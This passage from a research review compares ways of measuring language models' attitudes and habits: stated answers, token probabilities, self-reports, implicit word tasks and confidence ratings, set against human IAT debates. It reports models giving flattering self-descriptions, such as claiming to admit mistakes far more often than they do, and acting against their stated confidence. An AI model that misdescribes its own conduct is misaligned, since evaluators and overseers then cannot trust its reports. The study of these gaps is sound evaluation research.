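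This history is a reason not to assume that a measure taken inside a model predicts what an application will do. It is weaker evidence about a chatbot's answer probabilities, because embeddings aren't probabilities and developers usually trained the older models further for each application, which could change a bias after researchers had measured it.

### Three readouts of the same survey questions

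Shen, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting LLM Value Probing Strategies*, measured models' answers to 206 multiple-choice questions from the World Values Survey in three ways: the token probabilities of the option labels, the length-adjusted probability of the complete option (such as "A. Strongly agree"), and the choices in ten sampled replies. The models included Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 in several sizes.

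For the outcome, the researchers had GPT-4-turbo write scenarios in which people with opposing values would act differently. One survey question asks how important family is. In the matching scenario, someone's spouse suggests having their elderly parents move in, and the person either prepares a room or proposes a nearby care home. Each model rated how much it favored each action, and the researchers correlated these ratings with how strongly the model leaned toward the corresponding survey answer.

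Most correlations were between .1 and .3, for both written answers and answer probabilities. Written answers gave higher correlations in some models, about .4 for Qwen2.5 7B and 14B, but this advantage was not consistent. In smaller models and those that followed instructions poorly, the correlations were negative or indistinguishable from zero.

The readouts also differed in how much they changed when the researchers reworded the prompt, reversed the options or relabeled them. The probability of the complete option was the most stable overall, but it was not clearly a better predictor. Neither of the other two readouts was consistently more stable than the other under rewording.

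The study is close to the comparison that evaluators need, but its outcome is another stated opinion, because the models judged what a fictional person should do instead of acting themselves. All three readouts had trouble predicting even those judgments, so the main difficulty is probably that a general question about family differs so much from a particular family's decision.

### Self-reports and a probability probe in everyday tasks

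*AgentHabit* (Song, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measured models' actual behavior in more detail. Eighteen models carried out 86 everyday tasks, such as planning a trip or limiting a child's tablet use, three times each. They could search the web, run code and ask a simulated user questions. Another AI model classified each run on 23 aspects of behavior. One aspect was whether the model asked the user questions before its first answer, afterward, both or never. Together, the classifications form a profile of how often each model behaves in each way.

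Running and classifying thousands of tasks is expensive, so the researchers checked whether 14 of the models could report their own habits. They asked one multiple-choice question about each aspect ten times, varying the order of the options. They told the models to describe what they usually do, not what an ideal assistant should do.

For four open-weight models, the researchers also tried answer probabilities. They gave each model the question without the options and scored the full description of each behavior as a reply, using its average log-probability per token. They then turned the scores into a probability distribution with a softmax.

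They compared both measures with the observed behavior in two ways. Mode agreement is how often the behavior that a measure ranks first is also the model's most common behavior. Similarity compares the whole distributions. If a measure gives behavior $k$ the share $q_k$, and the model actually does it with frequency $p_k$, then

$$\text{similarity}=1-\frac{1}{2}\sum_k|p_k-q_k|$$

This is 1 when the distributions are identical and 0 when they don't overlap.

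| Model | Mode agreement, self-report | Mode agreement, probabilities | Similarity, self-report | Similarity, probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | 47.8% | 30.4% | .414 | .511 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 43.5% | 30.4% | .394 | .491 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 39.1% | 21.7% | .431 | .457 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 52.2% | 30.4% | .497 | .508 |
| Average | 45.7% | 28.3% | .434 | .492 |

In all four models, self-reports were better at identifying the most common behavior, and the probabilities had the higher similarity.

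### Why the two scores disagree

Similarity favors measures that spread probability across several behaviors. Suppose a model behaves in four ways with frequencies of 60%, 20%, 10% and 10%. If it names the first behavior every time it is asked, its self-report is right about the most common behavior, and the similarity is .60. If it names the second every time, the similarity is only .20. A distribution that gives each behavior 25% contains no information about the model, but its similarity is .65.

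The self-reports were much more concentrated than the behavior. On average, a model gave its most common answer 87% of the time, while the most common behavior occurred in 60% of runs and the top description in the probability measure had a 65% share. Song, Yang and colleagues say this helps explain why the probabilities scored higher on similarity.

The researchers calculated what a model would score if it answered every question at random ten times. Across the 14 models, random answers would reach a mode agreement of 33.3% and a similarity of .581. The real self-reports reached 50.9% and .479, so they were better than chance at naming the most common behavior but worse than chance on similarity. The probability measure's similarity of .492 is also below the random score, so it should not count as a success for probabilities.

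The 33.3% baseline is a little too high for the probabilities. Ten random answers often produce a tie for first place, and the researchers counted a match if any of the tied behaviors was correct, but the probability measure will almost never produce a tie. A single random guess on these questions, which have three to five options, would be right about 25% of the time, or about 23 times out of 92 across the four models and 23 aspects. The probabilities produced 26 matches and the self-reports 42.

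The distribution calculated from the probabilities also depends on the scoring rule. Suppose two descriptions are each 20 tokens long and have total log-probabilities of −60 and −80. Their averages per token are −3 and −4, which the softmax turns into shares of 73% and 27%. But the model is about 485 million times as likely to write the first description as the second. When the researchers used total log-probabilities instead of averages, the top description stayed the same on only 30.4% of the aspects.

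The experiment does not isolate the effect of the readout, because the self-report question listed the options and the probability question didn't. Reading the probabilities of the option letters in the original question would have isolated it. In Contreras's study, that method gave almost exactly the same questionnaire scores as written answers, so it might well have matched the self-reports here. The method that failed in *AgentHabit* scored descriptions that the model had not seen as options.

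### Self-reports that fit any model

Song, Yang and colleagues found that a model's self-report matched the observed behavior of the 13 other models almost as well as it matched the model's own. Average mode agreement was 48.7% for the other models and 50.9% for the model itself, and the similarities were .476 and .479. The self-reports mostly described how AI assistants tend to behave, with little information about what made each model different.

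There were exceptions. Claude Opus 5's self-report matched its own most common behavior on 56.5% of aspects and other models' on an average of 31.8%. Claude Haiku 4.5's self-report matched its own behavior less often than other models', at 34.8% versus 46.2%.

Some of the errors flattered the models. In 96% of answers, the models said that they explicitly admit a mistake when a user points one out. They did so in 23% of the cases where this applied, and it was the most common response for only one of the 14 models. But they also said more often than not that they apply a user's requirements inconsistently, so a bias toward flattering answers can't explain every error.

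An evaluator trying to predict how a new model will behave would probably learn more by observing a different model than by asking the new one. The observed profiles of two different models had an average similarity of about .80, far above the .479 for self-reports. Even so, self-reports were a better guide than answer probabilities to what a model usually does in this study.

### Ratings and paragraphs about human rights

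Answer probabilities can also fail to predict what the same model writes in longer answers. Samway, Takagi and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?*, gave models 144 scenarios in eight languages in which a government restricts a right, sometimes during an emergency. The models first rated the restriction from 1 (strongly reject) to 5 (strongly endorse). The researchers calculated the distribution of ratings from the token probabilities of the five numbers, or from ten sampled answers if the probabilities weren't available. The models also wrote five separate one-paragraph responses to each scenario, and GPT-4.1 placed each response on the same scale.

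The two distributions were close for Qwen 2.5 72B and far apart for Llama 3.3 70B. In a small comparison with four people on 20 scenarios, no model's ratings differed significantly from the people's ratings, but the paragraphs from nine of the 11 models did. Most of those nine models endorsed the restrictions more than the people did. An evaluator who read only the rating probabilities could have concluded that these models shared ordinary human judgments.

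Samway and colleagues changed both the response format and the readout, so we can't say how much of the difference comes from using probabilities. Classifying paragraphs is also imprecise. Two people who classified 100 of them gave the same score 56% of the time, although they were within one point 95% of the time. The paragraphs are more relevant than the probabilities for predicting advice because they resemble what a user might receive, but the researchers did not test either measure against a separate action.

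### Implicit measures made of generated text

Two studies with "implicit" measures did not use answer probabilities, though they may seem to support them. In *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2024) adapted the IAT to ordinary prompts. The model receives a list of words, such as "wedding" and "office," and writes one of two names, such as Julia or Ben, after each. The score is the share of Julia's words that fit the stereotype, plus the same share for Ben, minus 1. It is 1 if Julia gets only the wedding words and Ben only the office words, and 0 if each name gets an even mixture.

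This test revealed biases that direct questions had missed. On 98% of ambiguous questions from a standard bias test, GPT-4 correctly answered that it lacked enough information. But in one list, it paired "black" with all eight negative words and "white" with all eight positive ones. Across eight models, the researchers found stereotyped associations on 19 of 21 subjects.

They then asked GPT-4 to make related decisions, such as whether Julia or Ben should lead a workshop on weddings and who should lead one on management. Each one-point increase in the association score multiplied the odds of a stereotyped decision by 2.68. If the model made the stereotyped choice half the time at a score of 0, it would make it 73% of the time at a score of 1. A bias score from embeddings of the same prompts predicted the decisions less well.

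Abramski and colleagues cite this result as evidence that associations in generated text predict real-world bias better than measures from a model's representations. But the comparison was uneven. The embeddings came from text-embedding-3-small, a separate OpenAI model, not from GPT-4. GPT-4 also completed the word task and the decision in the same prompt, so its list of pairings may have made its decision more consistent with them. Bai and colleagues combined the tasks so that they could match each association score with a decision, but experiments by Kocielnik and colleagues showed that such relations can disappear when the tasks are in separate conversations.

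*Do Large Language Models Walk Their Talk?* (Andric, 2025) directly compared an implicit measure with self-reports in 24 models. For the implicit measure, the models sorted words like "generous" and "greedy" into "self-interest" and "other-interest." For the self-report, they rated their agreement with 15 statements about altruism. For the behavioral measure, they made a series of forced choices on behalf of a friend, such as whether the friend should spend a free Saturday relaxing or helping a neighbor move. All three measures came from generated text.

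| Predictor of altruistic choices | Correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Word sorting | .22 | −.19 to .57 |
| Self-report | .36 | −.04 to .66 |

Self-reports had the higher correlation, but both intervals include zero, and they overlap so much that the difference could easily be due to chance. Adding the word-sorting score to the self-report would raise the explained variation only from 13.2% to 14.3%. The word task had little chance of doing better, because sorting "generous" under other-interest tests knowledge of what the word means. The average score was .87 out of 1, and 42% of the models scored above .9, which left little variation to correlate with other measures.

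Andric also reports that the models overestimated their altruism, claiming 77.5% and acting at 65.6%, but the gap is not good evidence of overestimation because the two numbers measure different things. The first is the models' average self-rating on a scale from 1 to 7, converted to a percentage, and the second is the share of choices that favored other people. A model that rates itself 5.65 out of 7, which converts to 77.5%, hasn't predicted that it will make the altruistic choice 77.5% of the time.

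### Confidence and the decision to abstain

The clearest tests of stated answers and answer probabilities against the same action concern confidence. A model's confidence in an answer can be measured by the token probability of the option it chose or by the rating it writes when asked how sure it is. The tests check how well each measure predicts whether the model later stands by the answer or declines to give one. This matters in practice because a wrong answer to a medical question is usually worse than no answer.

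Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, put 1,000 factual questions with four options to GPT-4o and three open-weight models. They recorded the probability of the chosen option and then, in a separate prompt, asked the model to rate its confidence on a ten-step scale from "No chance" to "Almost certain." Later, they asked the questions again with a fifth option, which was not to answer. They modeled the probability of abstaining as

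$$P(\text{abstain})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\beta_0+\beta_C C+\beta_D D)}}$$

where $C$ is the earlier confidence and $D$ is the difficulty of the question. With invented values of $\beta_0=4$ and $\beta_C=-8$, and ignoring difficulty, a model would abstain half the time at a confidence of 50%, 88% of the time at 25%, and 12% of the time at 75%.

Both measures helped predict abstention in all four models, even when the researchers included them in the same equation. The written ratings added predictive information beyond the token probabilities, although they were worse at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. To test for a causal effect, the researchers identified a pattern of internal activity in Gemma 3 27B that separated high-confidence from low-confidence cases. Adding this pattern while the model worked made it abstain less, and subtracting it made it abstain more.

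A second study by Kumaran (2026), *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, examined the two measures more closely. Models first answered questions and rated their confidence in response to prompts that didn't mention abstention. In a later prompt, each model saw its earlier answer and decided whether to show it to a user or say "I don't know." Four of the models answered without reasoning, so their token probabilities for the options were meaningful.

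The study measures prediction with the AUROC. For abstention, this is the probability that a randomly chosen answer the model kept had higher confidence than a randomly chosen answer it withdrew. A value of .5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The AUROC also measures how well confidence separates correct answers from incorrect ones.

Written confidence predicted correctness poorly, with AUROCs of .51 to .68, compared with .62 to .80 for token probabilities. But it usually predicted abstention much better than it predicted correctness. Across models and datasets, the median improvement in AUROC was .13 for ratings on the ten-step scale and .20 for ratings from 0 to 100, compared with .02 for token probabilities.

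These improvements don't show that written confidence predicts abstention better than token probabilities do. Suppose written confidence has an AUROC of .58 for correctness and .72 for abstention, and token probabilities have .71 and .73. Written confidence improves more, but only because its AUROC for correctness was lower. The two predict abstention about equally well.

A better comparison comes from equations that included all the measures at once. Kumaran divided the variation these equations explained into the part unique to each measure and the part the measures shared.

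| Median share of the explained variation | Abstention | Correctness |
|---|---|---|
| Shared among the measures | 45% | not reported as a median |
| Unique to written confidence | 34% | 2% |
| Unique to token probabilities | 11% | 42% to 87% (full range) |

For abstention, the 34% comes from whichever of the two written ratings did better in each case, so the comparison slightly favors written confidence over the one token measure. The difference is still large. With these models, an evaluator who already had the token probabilities could have predicted abstention better by also asking the model how confident it was, but asking would have added almost nothing to a prediction of whether the answer was right.

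Written confidence still predicted the model's decision after Kumaran removed everything it shared with the token probabilities, but the remaining part was barely related to correctness. This supports the idea that a confidence rating partly reflects how likely the model is to stand by its answer.

The written rating may predict abstention better more because of the question asked than because the answer is text. The confidence and abstention prompts both ask the model to judge an answer it has already given, whereas the token probability comes from choosing that answer. The written rating therefore corresponds more closely to the decision to abstain. An evaluator could separate the two explanations by reading the token probabilities of the ten confidence ratings. If those predicted abstention as well as the written rating did, the advantage would come from the question.

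### Confidence when the stakes change

A measure can show which answers a model is most likely to withdraw but still mislead an evaluator about how many it will withdraw. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one costs $\lambda$ points and abstaining scores zero. A model that wants the highest expected score should answer only if its probability of being right is above

$$\frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}$$

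The confidence threshold for answering is 50% when the penalty for a mistake is 1 point and 90% when it is 9 points. A model that is 70% confident should answer in the first case and abstain in the second.

*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) found that increasing the penalty for a mistake had a negligible effect on how often models abstained, even though they were told the penalty. Their stated confidence was informative enough that a simple rule applied to it afterward would have avoided large losses. An evaluator who assumed the models would follow such a rule themselves would have predicted far too many abstentions at high penalties.

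*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) reports a related mismatch. The researchers estimated the stated probability at which a model was equally likely to act or not, and compared it with the rule in the model's instructions. Capable models' stated probabilities were informative about their other answers, but the models did not necessarily act as if they had applied the rule to those probabilities. A forecaster would therefore do better to estimate a model's threshold from a sample of its decisions than to take it from the instructions.

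Similar contradictions occur outside question answering. *Confident at the moment of action* (2026) cites concurrent research in which models' actions often contradicted the confidence they had stated separately. The actions included betting in prediction markets, calling tools and responding to users who challenged an answer.

Agreement can be much closer when a model states its beliefs while doing the task. In *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026), five models chose a series of experiments, and the researchers compared the models' stated beliefs with the beliefs implied by their choices at the same steps. Across 13,484 passages of reasoning, the correlation was .76 and the rank correlation was .55. A monitor that reads an agent's reasoning as it works could use this correlation, but an evaluator who asks about the agent's beliefs in a separate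 conversation beforehand can't assume it will hold.

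## Whether the gap shows two kinds of attitude

When a model's measures disagree, it is tempting to conclude that the model has a hidden attitude behind the one it states. The argument has four steps:

1. Two measures of the same model disagree, such as its stated answers and its answer probabilities, or its replies to direct and indirect questions.
2. Each measure reflects a different process, one quick and associative, the other considered.
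3. Each process draws on an attitude of its own.
4. The model therefore has a hidden attitude as well as a stated one.

People who think the gap shows two kinds of attitude often add that the hidden attitude is the real one and will show in what the model does. If they are right, a developer could train a model to give better stated answers without changing how it behaves.

The disagreement between stated answers and answer probabilities is well established. But the two measures may not reflect different processes, and even if they do, two processes don't have to involve two attitudes. Psychologists have debated both points about people for more than twenty years.

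### Two processes without two attitudes

Russell Fazio's MODE model (for "motivation and opportunity as determinants") uses a single attitude to explain the disagreement. In it, seeing a person or thing automatically brings a stored evaluation to mind, and someone with the motivation and opportunity to think can then correct for it. An interviewer who feels uneasy about an older applicant but wants to be fair can write a fair rating on a form, whereas an IAT leaves no time to correct a key press. *The Gender Violence*, an article about an IAT on partner violence, cites Fazio for the view that the test indirectly measures the same attitudes that questionnaires measure.

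Bertram Gawronski and Galen Bodenhausen's 2006 associative-propositional account describes two processes. An associative process activates evaluations whether or not the person believes them. A propositional process then checks whether those evaluations are consistent with the person's other beliefs. If the thought "I dislike old people" conflicts with "it is wrong to judge people by their age," the person may reject it and report a neutral opinion. An implicit measure reflects the activated evaluation, and a questionnaire the result of the check. On this account, the two measures can differ without a second attitude in memory, because the considered judgment starts from the activated evaluation.

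Timothy Wilson, Samuel Lindsey and Tonya Schooler did propose two attitudes in 2000. They argued that when people change their minds, the old attitude can remain in memory and come to mind automatically, while the new one takes effort to retrieve. This resembles the common view that post-training adds acceptable answers on top of what a base language model learned. Evidence for either of the other theories would not support that view.

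*The Four Deadly Sins of Implicit Attitude Research* objects to treating a type of measure as a type of attitude. Both indirect and direct measures vary a lot in how automatic the responses are. *Relationships between the race implicit association test and other measures* notes that people can even fake their IAT results to some extent.

### Predicting one's own IAT results

To test whether implicit attitudes are hidden from the people who have them, Adam Hahn and colleagues asked participants in 2014 to predict their results on five IATs, each about a pair of social groups. The predictions were fairly accurate, which suggests that people have some awareness of these attitudes. *Awareness of Implicit Attitudes Revisited* (Goedderz, Rahmani Azad and Hahn, 2024) combined 17 replications and found an average correlation of .56 between predictions and results, after a statistical correction.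 The correlation was .61 in laboratories and .37 online.

These are correlations within each person, across the five tests. They show that people know which groups they will favor most strongly, but they don't show whether people know how biased they are compared with others.

People might also predict accurately without looking inward, just by knowing which groups their society looks down on. *Self-Awareness and Stereotypes* (Rahmani Azad, Goedderz and Hahn, 2022) tested this for gender stereotypes by comparing each person's predictions with those of randomly chosen other participants. People's own predictions were significantly better, so shared knowledge can't account for all of the accuracy. The self-reports in *AgentHabit* did much worse on a similar test, fitting other models' behavior almost as well as the model's own.

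Kurdi, Melnikoff and Morris (2024), in *Awareness of Experimentally Created Implicit Attitudes*, ruled out background knowledge in another way. In four studies with 4,448 participants, they created new attitudes and shifted the implicit and explicit ones in opposite directions. Participants' predictions of their implicit results were either unrelated to those results or accurate only for people whose two attitudes agreed. *Unconscious mental content in implicit evaluation* reports eight such experiments with 6,794 participants, who often expected their implicit evaluations to move in the opposite direction from the real change. People may therefore predict familiar biases partly by inferring them from what they already think.

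These experiments are the best human evidence for the hidden-attitude reading, because the researchers moved the two measures apart on purpose. But producing a separation in a laboratory doesn't show that hidden attitudes explain the ordinary gap between questionnaires and IATs. In *Facing one's implicit biases*, Hahn and Gawronski found that people who had predicted their IAT responses to familiar groups then reported preferences closer to their implicit ones, so a change in what people had just been thinking about was enough to narrow the gap.

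### Beliefs, traits and measurement error

The philosopher Eric Mandelbaum argues that implicit attitudes behave like beliefs. People who dislike Anna and learn that she dislikes Ben tend to like Ben more, even on implicit measures, as if they had reasoned that an enemy's enemy is a friend. If their minds only linked pleasant things with pleasant things and unpleasant with unpleasant, they should like Ben less, since everything they have heard about him is unpleasant. The psychologist Jan De Houwer makes a similar case from experiments in which IAT scores changed after people were merely told that certain unfamiliar names would later appear with pleasant words. If Mandelbaum and De Houwer are right, a person whose explicit and implicit measures differ may simply hold inconsistent beliefs, which is common and doesn't require a separate kind of attitude.

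The philosopher Edouard Machery treats an attitude as a trait, like courage. Someone with an attitude toward a group is disposed to feel, think and act in certain ways toward its members across many situations. Many different mental processes contribute to that disposition, and each test measures a few of them, so we should expect weak correlations between tests. On this view, it makes no sense to ask which test reveals the real attitude. If the view is applied to language models, evaluators should sample a model's behavior widely instead of searching for one measure that reveals its attitude. A model's responses could also vary so much that it has no attitude on the subject.

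Ulrich Schimmack's objection is statistical. If implicit attitudes are separate from explicit ones, two implicit measures of the same attitude should agree with each other better than either agrees with a self-report. This property is called discriminant validity. One alternative to the IAT is evaluative priming, which measures how much a brief look at a person or thing speeds up or slows down the sorting of pleasant and unpleasant words. Schimmack (2021), in *Invalid Claims About the Validity of Implicit Association Tests*, gives these correlations from one large dataset:

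| Subject | IAT and priming | IAT and self-report | Priming and self-report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political orientation | .38 | .63 | .39 |
| Race | .24 | .31 | .15 |
| Self-esteem | .02 | .13 | −.05 |

In every row, the IAT agrees better with self-report than with the other implicit measure. In *The Implicit Association Test*, the article that began the exchange, Schimmack estimated that only about 20% of the variation in race IAT scores reflects racial preferences, compared with 64% for political orientation. He concluded that implicit measures and self-reports capture mostly the same attitudes, and that the gap between them is mostly error.

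Michelangelo Vianello and Yoav Bar-Anan, who had collected the data, replied in *Can the Implicit Association Test Measure Automatic Judgment?* (2021) that other reasonable assumptions lead to different conclusions. For example, in their analysis, implicit political attitudes predicted past voting with a standardized weight of .66 and explicit ones with a weight of .10. In Schimmack's analysis of the same data, the weights were .11 and .71. Schimmack points out that implicit and explicit attitudes correlated at about .9 in Vianello and Bar-Anan's analysis. With so much overlap, the data can hardly show how much each one contributes to the prediction.

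Kurdi, Ratliff and Cunningham (2021), in *Can the Implicit Association Test Serve as a Valid Measure*, consider Schimmack's results compatible with several existing theories and think the IAT can still be a valid measure of automatic processes. Their defense of the IAT doesn't require a second attitude, since an automatic process and a deliberate one can act on the same attitude. The dispute continued in December 2025, when Replication Index's *Is the Implicit Association Test Too Big To Fail?* repeated the charge that the test spread before anyone had validated it properly.

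### Changing implicit scores

Correlations alone can't settle the matter, as the voting example shows. A better test is to change one measure and see whether behavior changes too. *A Meta-Analysis of Procedures to Change Implicit Measures* (Forscher, Lai and colleagues, 2019) combined 492 studies with 87,418 participants. The procedures included training new associations, giving people goals, and tiring them mentally. Many changed implicit scores, but usually by less than 0.3 standard deviations. The procedures changed explicit measures less, and behavior hardly at all. Forscher and colleagues also tested whether changes in implicit scores led to changes in behavior, known as mediation, and found no sign that they did.

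This counts against implicit attitudes strongly influencing behavior, but it is weaker evidence against a small influence. Suppose a procedure lowers implicit scores by 0.3 standard deviations, and each standard deviation changes behavior by 0.10 standard deviations, in line with the IAT's average correlation in the 2018 meta-analysis. Behavior would then be expected to change by 0.3 × 0.10, or 0.03 standard deviations. A single study would need about 35,000 participants for an 80% chance of detecting that change. Most of the procedures were also brief and took place in one session, so they may have changed how people performed on the test without changing their attitudes.

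### One network and five explanations

A language model uses the same parameters to produce its text and its answer probabilities. When both come from the same question, answered in a single token with ordinary sampling, the stated answers are drawn from those probabilities, so a gap between the two can't be a sign of a second process.

The hidden-attitude argument is more plausible when the measures use different questions, or when the model reasons before one answer and not the other. Sharing parameters does not prove that a model has only one attitude, any more than having one brain proves it of a person. A network could learn one mechanism for describing itself and a partly separate one for acting. But at least four other explanations also predict a gap:

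| Explanation | What causes the gap | What an evaluator should see |
|---|---|---|
| Readout error | The evaluator reads the wrong token or uses a misleading length correction | The gap disappears after counting complete replies |
| Different question | One measure asks about the model in general and the other about a situation | The gap remains with a single readout and shrinks when the questions match |
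| Reasoning | The model writes text that changes its answer | The gap appears when the model reasons, and depends on what it writes |
| Training in self-description | Post-training changes what a model says about itself more than what it does | The gap grows as training continues |
| Two attitudes | Separate mechanisms produce the two answers | Some interventions change one measure only, others change the other only |

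Several of these can be true at once. Readout error accounted for much of the mismatch in 2023 models, and figures from Song, Choi and colleagues suggest that changing the question usually matters more than changing the readout.

### What reasoning does to word associations

If a model's reasoning worked like human deliberation, it should weaken automatic associations in general. Apsel and Jones tested this in *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026). They used the word-pairing task from Bai and colleagues, in which a score of 1 means fully stereotyped pairings and 0 means no stereotyping. They tested each of 15 stereotypes 50 times, with and without reasoning.

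| Models | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 and o3 | .41 | .13 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | .59 | .18 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | .52 | .49 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | .46 | .46 |

Reasoning greatly reduced the bias in models from two of the four developers and barely changed it in the others. The Claude result is the most informative, because the researchers switched reasoning on and off in the same model. The OpenAI row compares two models, so other differences between them could explain part of the drop. For Llama, "reasoning" meant only a prompt to think step by step.

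Apsel and Jones then repeated the test with words that have no social meaning. "Cause" and "restore" are fairly neutral words, but people mostly write about causing damage and restoring peace. People have pleasant or unpleasant associations with such words that don't appear in their direct ratings. The models had these associations too, and reasoning did not reduce them. For the OpenAI and Claude models, the scores rose slightly with reasoning, though not significantly.

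The result doesn't fit the idea of a general deliberate process that overrides associations. Apsel and Jones suggest instead that reasoning lets a model apply values its developers trained into it, and developers don't train models to be fair to words like "cause." Their check that the models consider these words neutral is weak. It compared only four words of each kind, and for Claude the difference in ratings was close to significant (p = .069). If Claude rates "restore" as more pleasant than "cause," its direct and indirect answers already agreed, so there was no gap for reasoning to close.

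The fall in Claude's scores shows that the same parameters can give quite different answers with and without reasoning, but not that either answer is the true one. If Claude will be used with reasoning on, an evaluator who wants to predict what it will do should test it with reasoning on.

### Dutch street language in people and models

In *Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal* (November 2026), Oldenhof, Rosseel and colleagues gave 83 people and seven models similar tests to measure how strongly they associate Straattaal with a migration background. Straattaal, or "street language," is a way of speaking Dutch that borrows words from Sranan, Moroccan languages, Papiamento and English. For example, a speaker might say *doekoe* for money instead of the standard *geld*.

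The people took an Implicit Association Test (IAT) that paired Straattaal and standard words with names like Mohamed and Martijn. The models assigned each word to one of two names. Both groups also rated each way of speaking from 0 ("without migration background") to 100 ("with migration background"). People and most of the models made the expected association on both measures.

The rank correlation between the indirect and direct measures was .19 in people. In models it was .58 when the prompt did not name the two ways of speaking or the social groups, and it rose to .67 or .73 (the paper gives both figures) when the prompt did. Oldenhof and colleagues suggest that people may have partly separate automatic and deliberate processes, while a model relies on the same learned associations in both tests.

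The human and model correlations are less comparable than they look. Nearly everyone in the human sample had a strong association on the IAT, which left little variation to correlate with anything, while the models' average scores ranged from .05 to .87. Each model's score was also an average over many prompts, so it was less noisy than one person's IAT score. Finally, the models answered as a Straattaal speaker, as a non-speaker, or with no instruction. Answering as a speaker lowered both measures, so the instructions produced some of the correlation.

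The two measures could still disagree within an individual model. Gemma 3 12B showed a clear stereotype on the word task, with a score of .48, but its direct ratings of the two ways of speaking differed by only two points, in the opposite direction. The argument at the start of this section implies that the model has a hidden attitude, but the gap may instead reflect unreliable ratings. The rating differences varied widely with the prompt, with a standard deviation of 30 points, so an average near zero may combine large differences in both directions.

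The researchers also gave the models' word task to 40 people. In 100 of 160 tests, people put every Straattaal word with the migrant name and every standard word with the other name. They were apparently sorting by category deliberately. An indirect task therefore doesn't necessarily measure anything automatic, even in people. Many studies use this task to find "implicit bias" in models, so their results are evidence of associations but not of a separate implicit process.

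### Training that changes only the direct answers

*Explicit vs. Implicit* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports the finding that looks most like a hidden attitude. For the indirect measure, a model completed sentences such as "___ relates to career as ___ relates to family" with names from a shuffled list of men's and women's names. For the direct measure, it was given the stereotypical sentence with the groups named and chose one of five options from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree." Both measures used text generated at a temperature of 0, and each score is the share of responses that were stereotypical.

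| Model | Gender and career, indirect | Gender and career, direct | Race, indirect | Race, direct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | .94 | .12 | .45 | .01 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | .89 | .21 | .32 | .01 |
| GPT-4o | .81 | .14 | .37 | .01 |
| Llama 2 70B | .48 | .00 | .29 | .00 |

The scoring creates part of this gap. A model with no stereotypes can answer "neutral" on the direct measure and score zero, but on the indirect measure it has to pick names. If it picks two at random from ten names, five from each group, the result is stereotypical with probability 5/10 × 5/9, or .28. If it always picks one name from each group, the probability is .50. The race scores of .29 to .45 are therefore not good evidence of strong hidden racism, but the gender scores above .80 do show a real association.

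Zhao and colleagues also gave the base versions of two small Llama 3.2 models preference training, which teaches a model to favor the better of two replies. They used data about harmless behavior and tested the models every 100 training steps. The direct bias fell almost to zero, while the indirect bias stayed roughly stable.

When an intervention changes one measure but not the other, the result is called a dissociation. This one fits the two-attitude reading, but it also fits a single bias that training weakened but didn't remove. Suppose training lowers a model's log-odds of pairing men with careers from 3 to 1. At a temperature of 0, the model still picks the stereotypical pairing every time, so its indirect score doesn't change. But the weaker bias may move its rating from "agree" to "neutral," which would lower its direct score to zero. Answer probabilities would have helped distinguish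 the two explanations. If the log-odds fell during training, the model had one bias that the two tests detected at different thresholds. If the log-odds stayed at 3, the case for separate mechanisms would be much stronger.

The gap may also arise because the preference data taught the models to reject objectionable statements when asked about their views, a skill the word task doesn't use. If so, the models have learned how to answer one type of question, and a hidden opinion about women and careers isn't needed to explain the gap.

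The same study compared base Llama models of different sizes. The largest had the lowest direct bias (.03) and a high indirect bias (about .72). But a small model that can barely do the gap-filling task will choose names nearly at random and score around .28 for indirect bias, so some of the increase with size may come from better performance on the task.

### Preferences that form during reasoning

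Answer probabilities and stated answers can also differ because they are taken at different points in the same decision. In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had the open-weight model gpt-oss-20b navigate a maze drawn in text, where it had to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. They cut its reasoning short at many points, forced it to choose one of the four directions and read the probability of each.

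In the first tenth of the reasoning, the direction the model eventually took had an average probability of 35%, little more than the 25% of a random guess. In the last quarter, its average probability was 92%. The most probable direction changed an average of six times per decision before it settled, typically about halfway through the reasoning. At the last point measured, the forced choice matched the real move in all 1,276 decisions.

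An evaluator who read the probabilities only at the start would often have seen them favor a different action from the one the model took, because the model hadn't finished deciding. In the 753 decisions in which the researchers could identify where the model wrote down its choice, the probabilities had nearly always settled earlier, by a median of 523 tokens. At least in this maze, forced-choice probabilities are a useful early predictor of the action for someone monitoring an agent while it reasons.

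Okcu and colleagues changed the model's reasoning to find out what causes its choice. When they gave it reasoning from a different decision, it put 60% to 67% probability on the move that reasoning had led to and 13% to 17% on the original move. Adding one sentence in favor of the second most likely direction made that direction the most likely in every case where the model had been less than 70% sure, and in 62.5% of cases where it had been at least 95% sure. Adding a neutral sentence changed the most likely direction in 9.6% of cases.

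Editing the model's internal activity had far less effect. The researchers chose a site whose activity predicted how decided the model was (rank correlation .77). Pushing that activity in a particular direction produced the intended move in 3.6% of cases, the same rate as a random push of the same size. Even replacing all the activity at the site with activity from another decision redirected the model in only 20.8% of cases.

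A measure taken inside a model can therefore reveal something about its state without controlling what it does. If an evaluator finds a pattern that looks like a hidden preference, the next step is to change the pattern and see whether the behavior changes. The negative result applies only to the edits the researchers tried on one model, and stronger edits might change the behavior. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues did change how often Gemma 3 27B abstained by adding and subtracting a pattern linked to confidence. A maze also has correct moves, so we can use it to study how a decision forms but not whether a model holds two opinions on a question of value.

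### What would count as evidence

Convincing evidence for two attitudes would have to include a double dissociation, in which one intervention changes only the model's stated answers and another changes only its answer probabilities. A single dissociation can arise because one measure is more sensitive than the other, but a difference in sensitivity can't explain both results.

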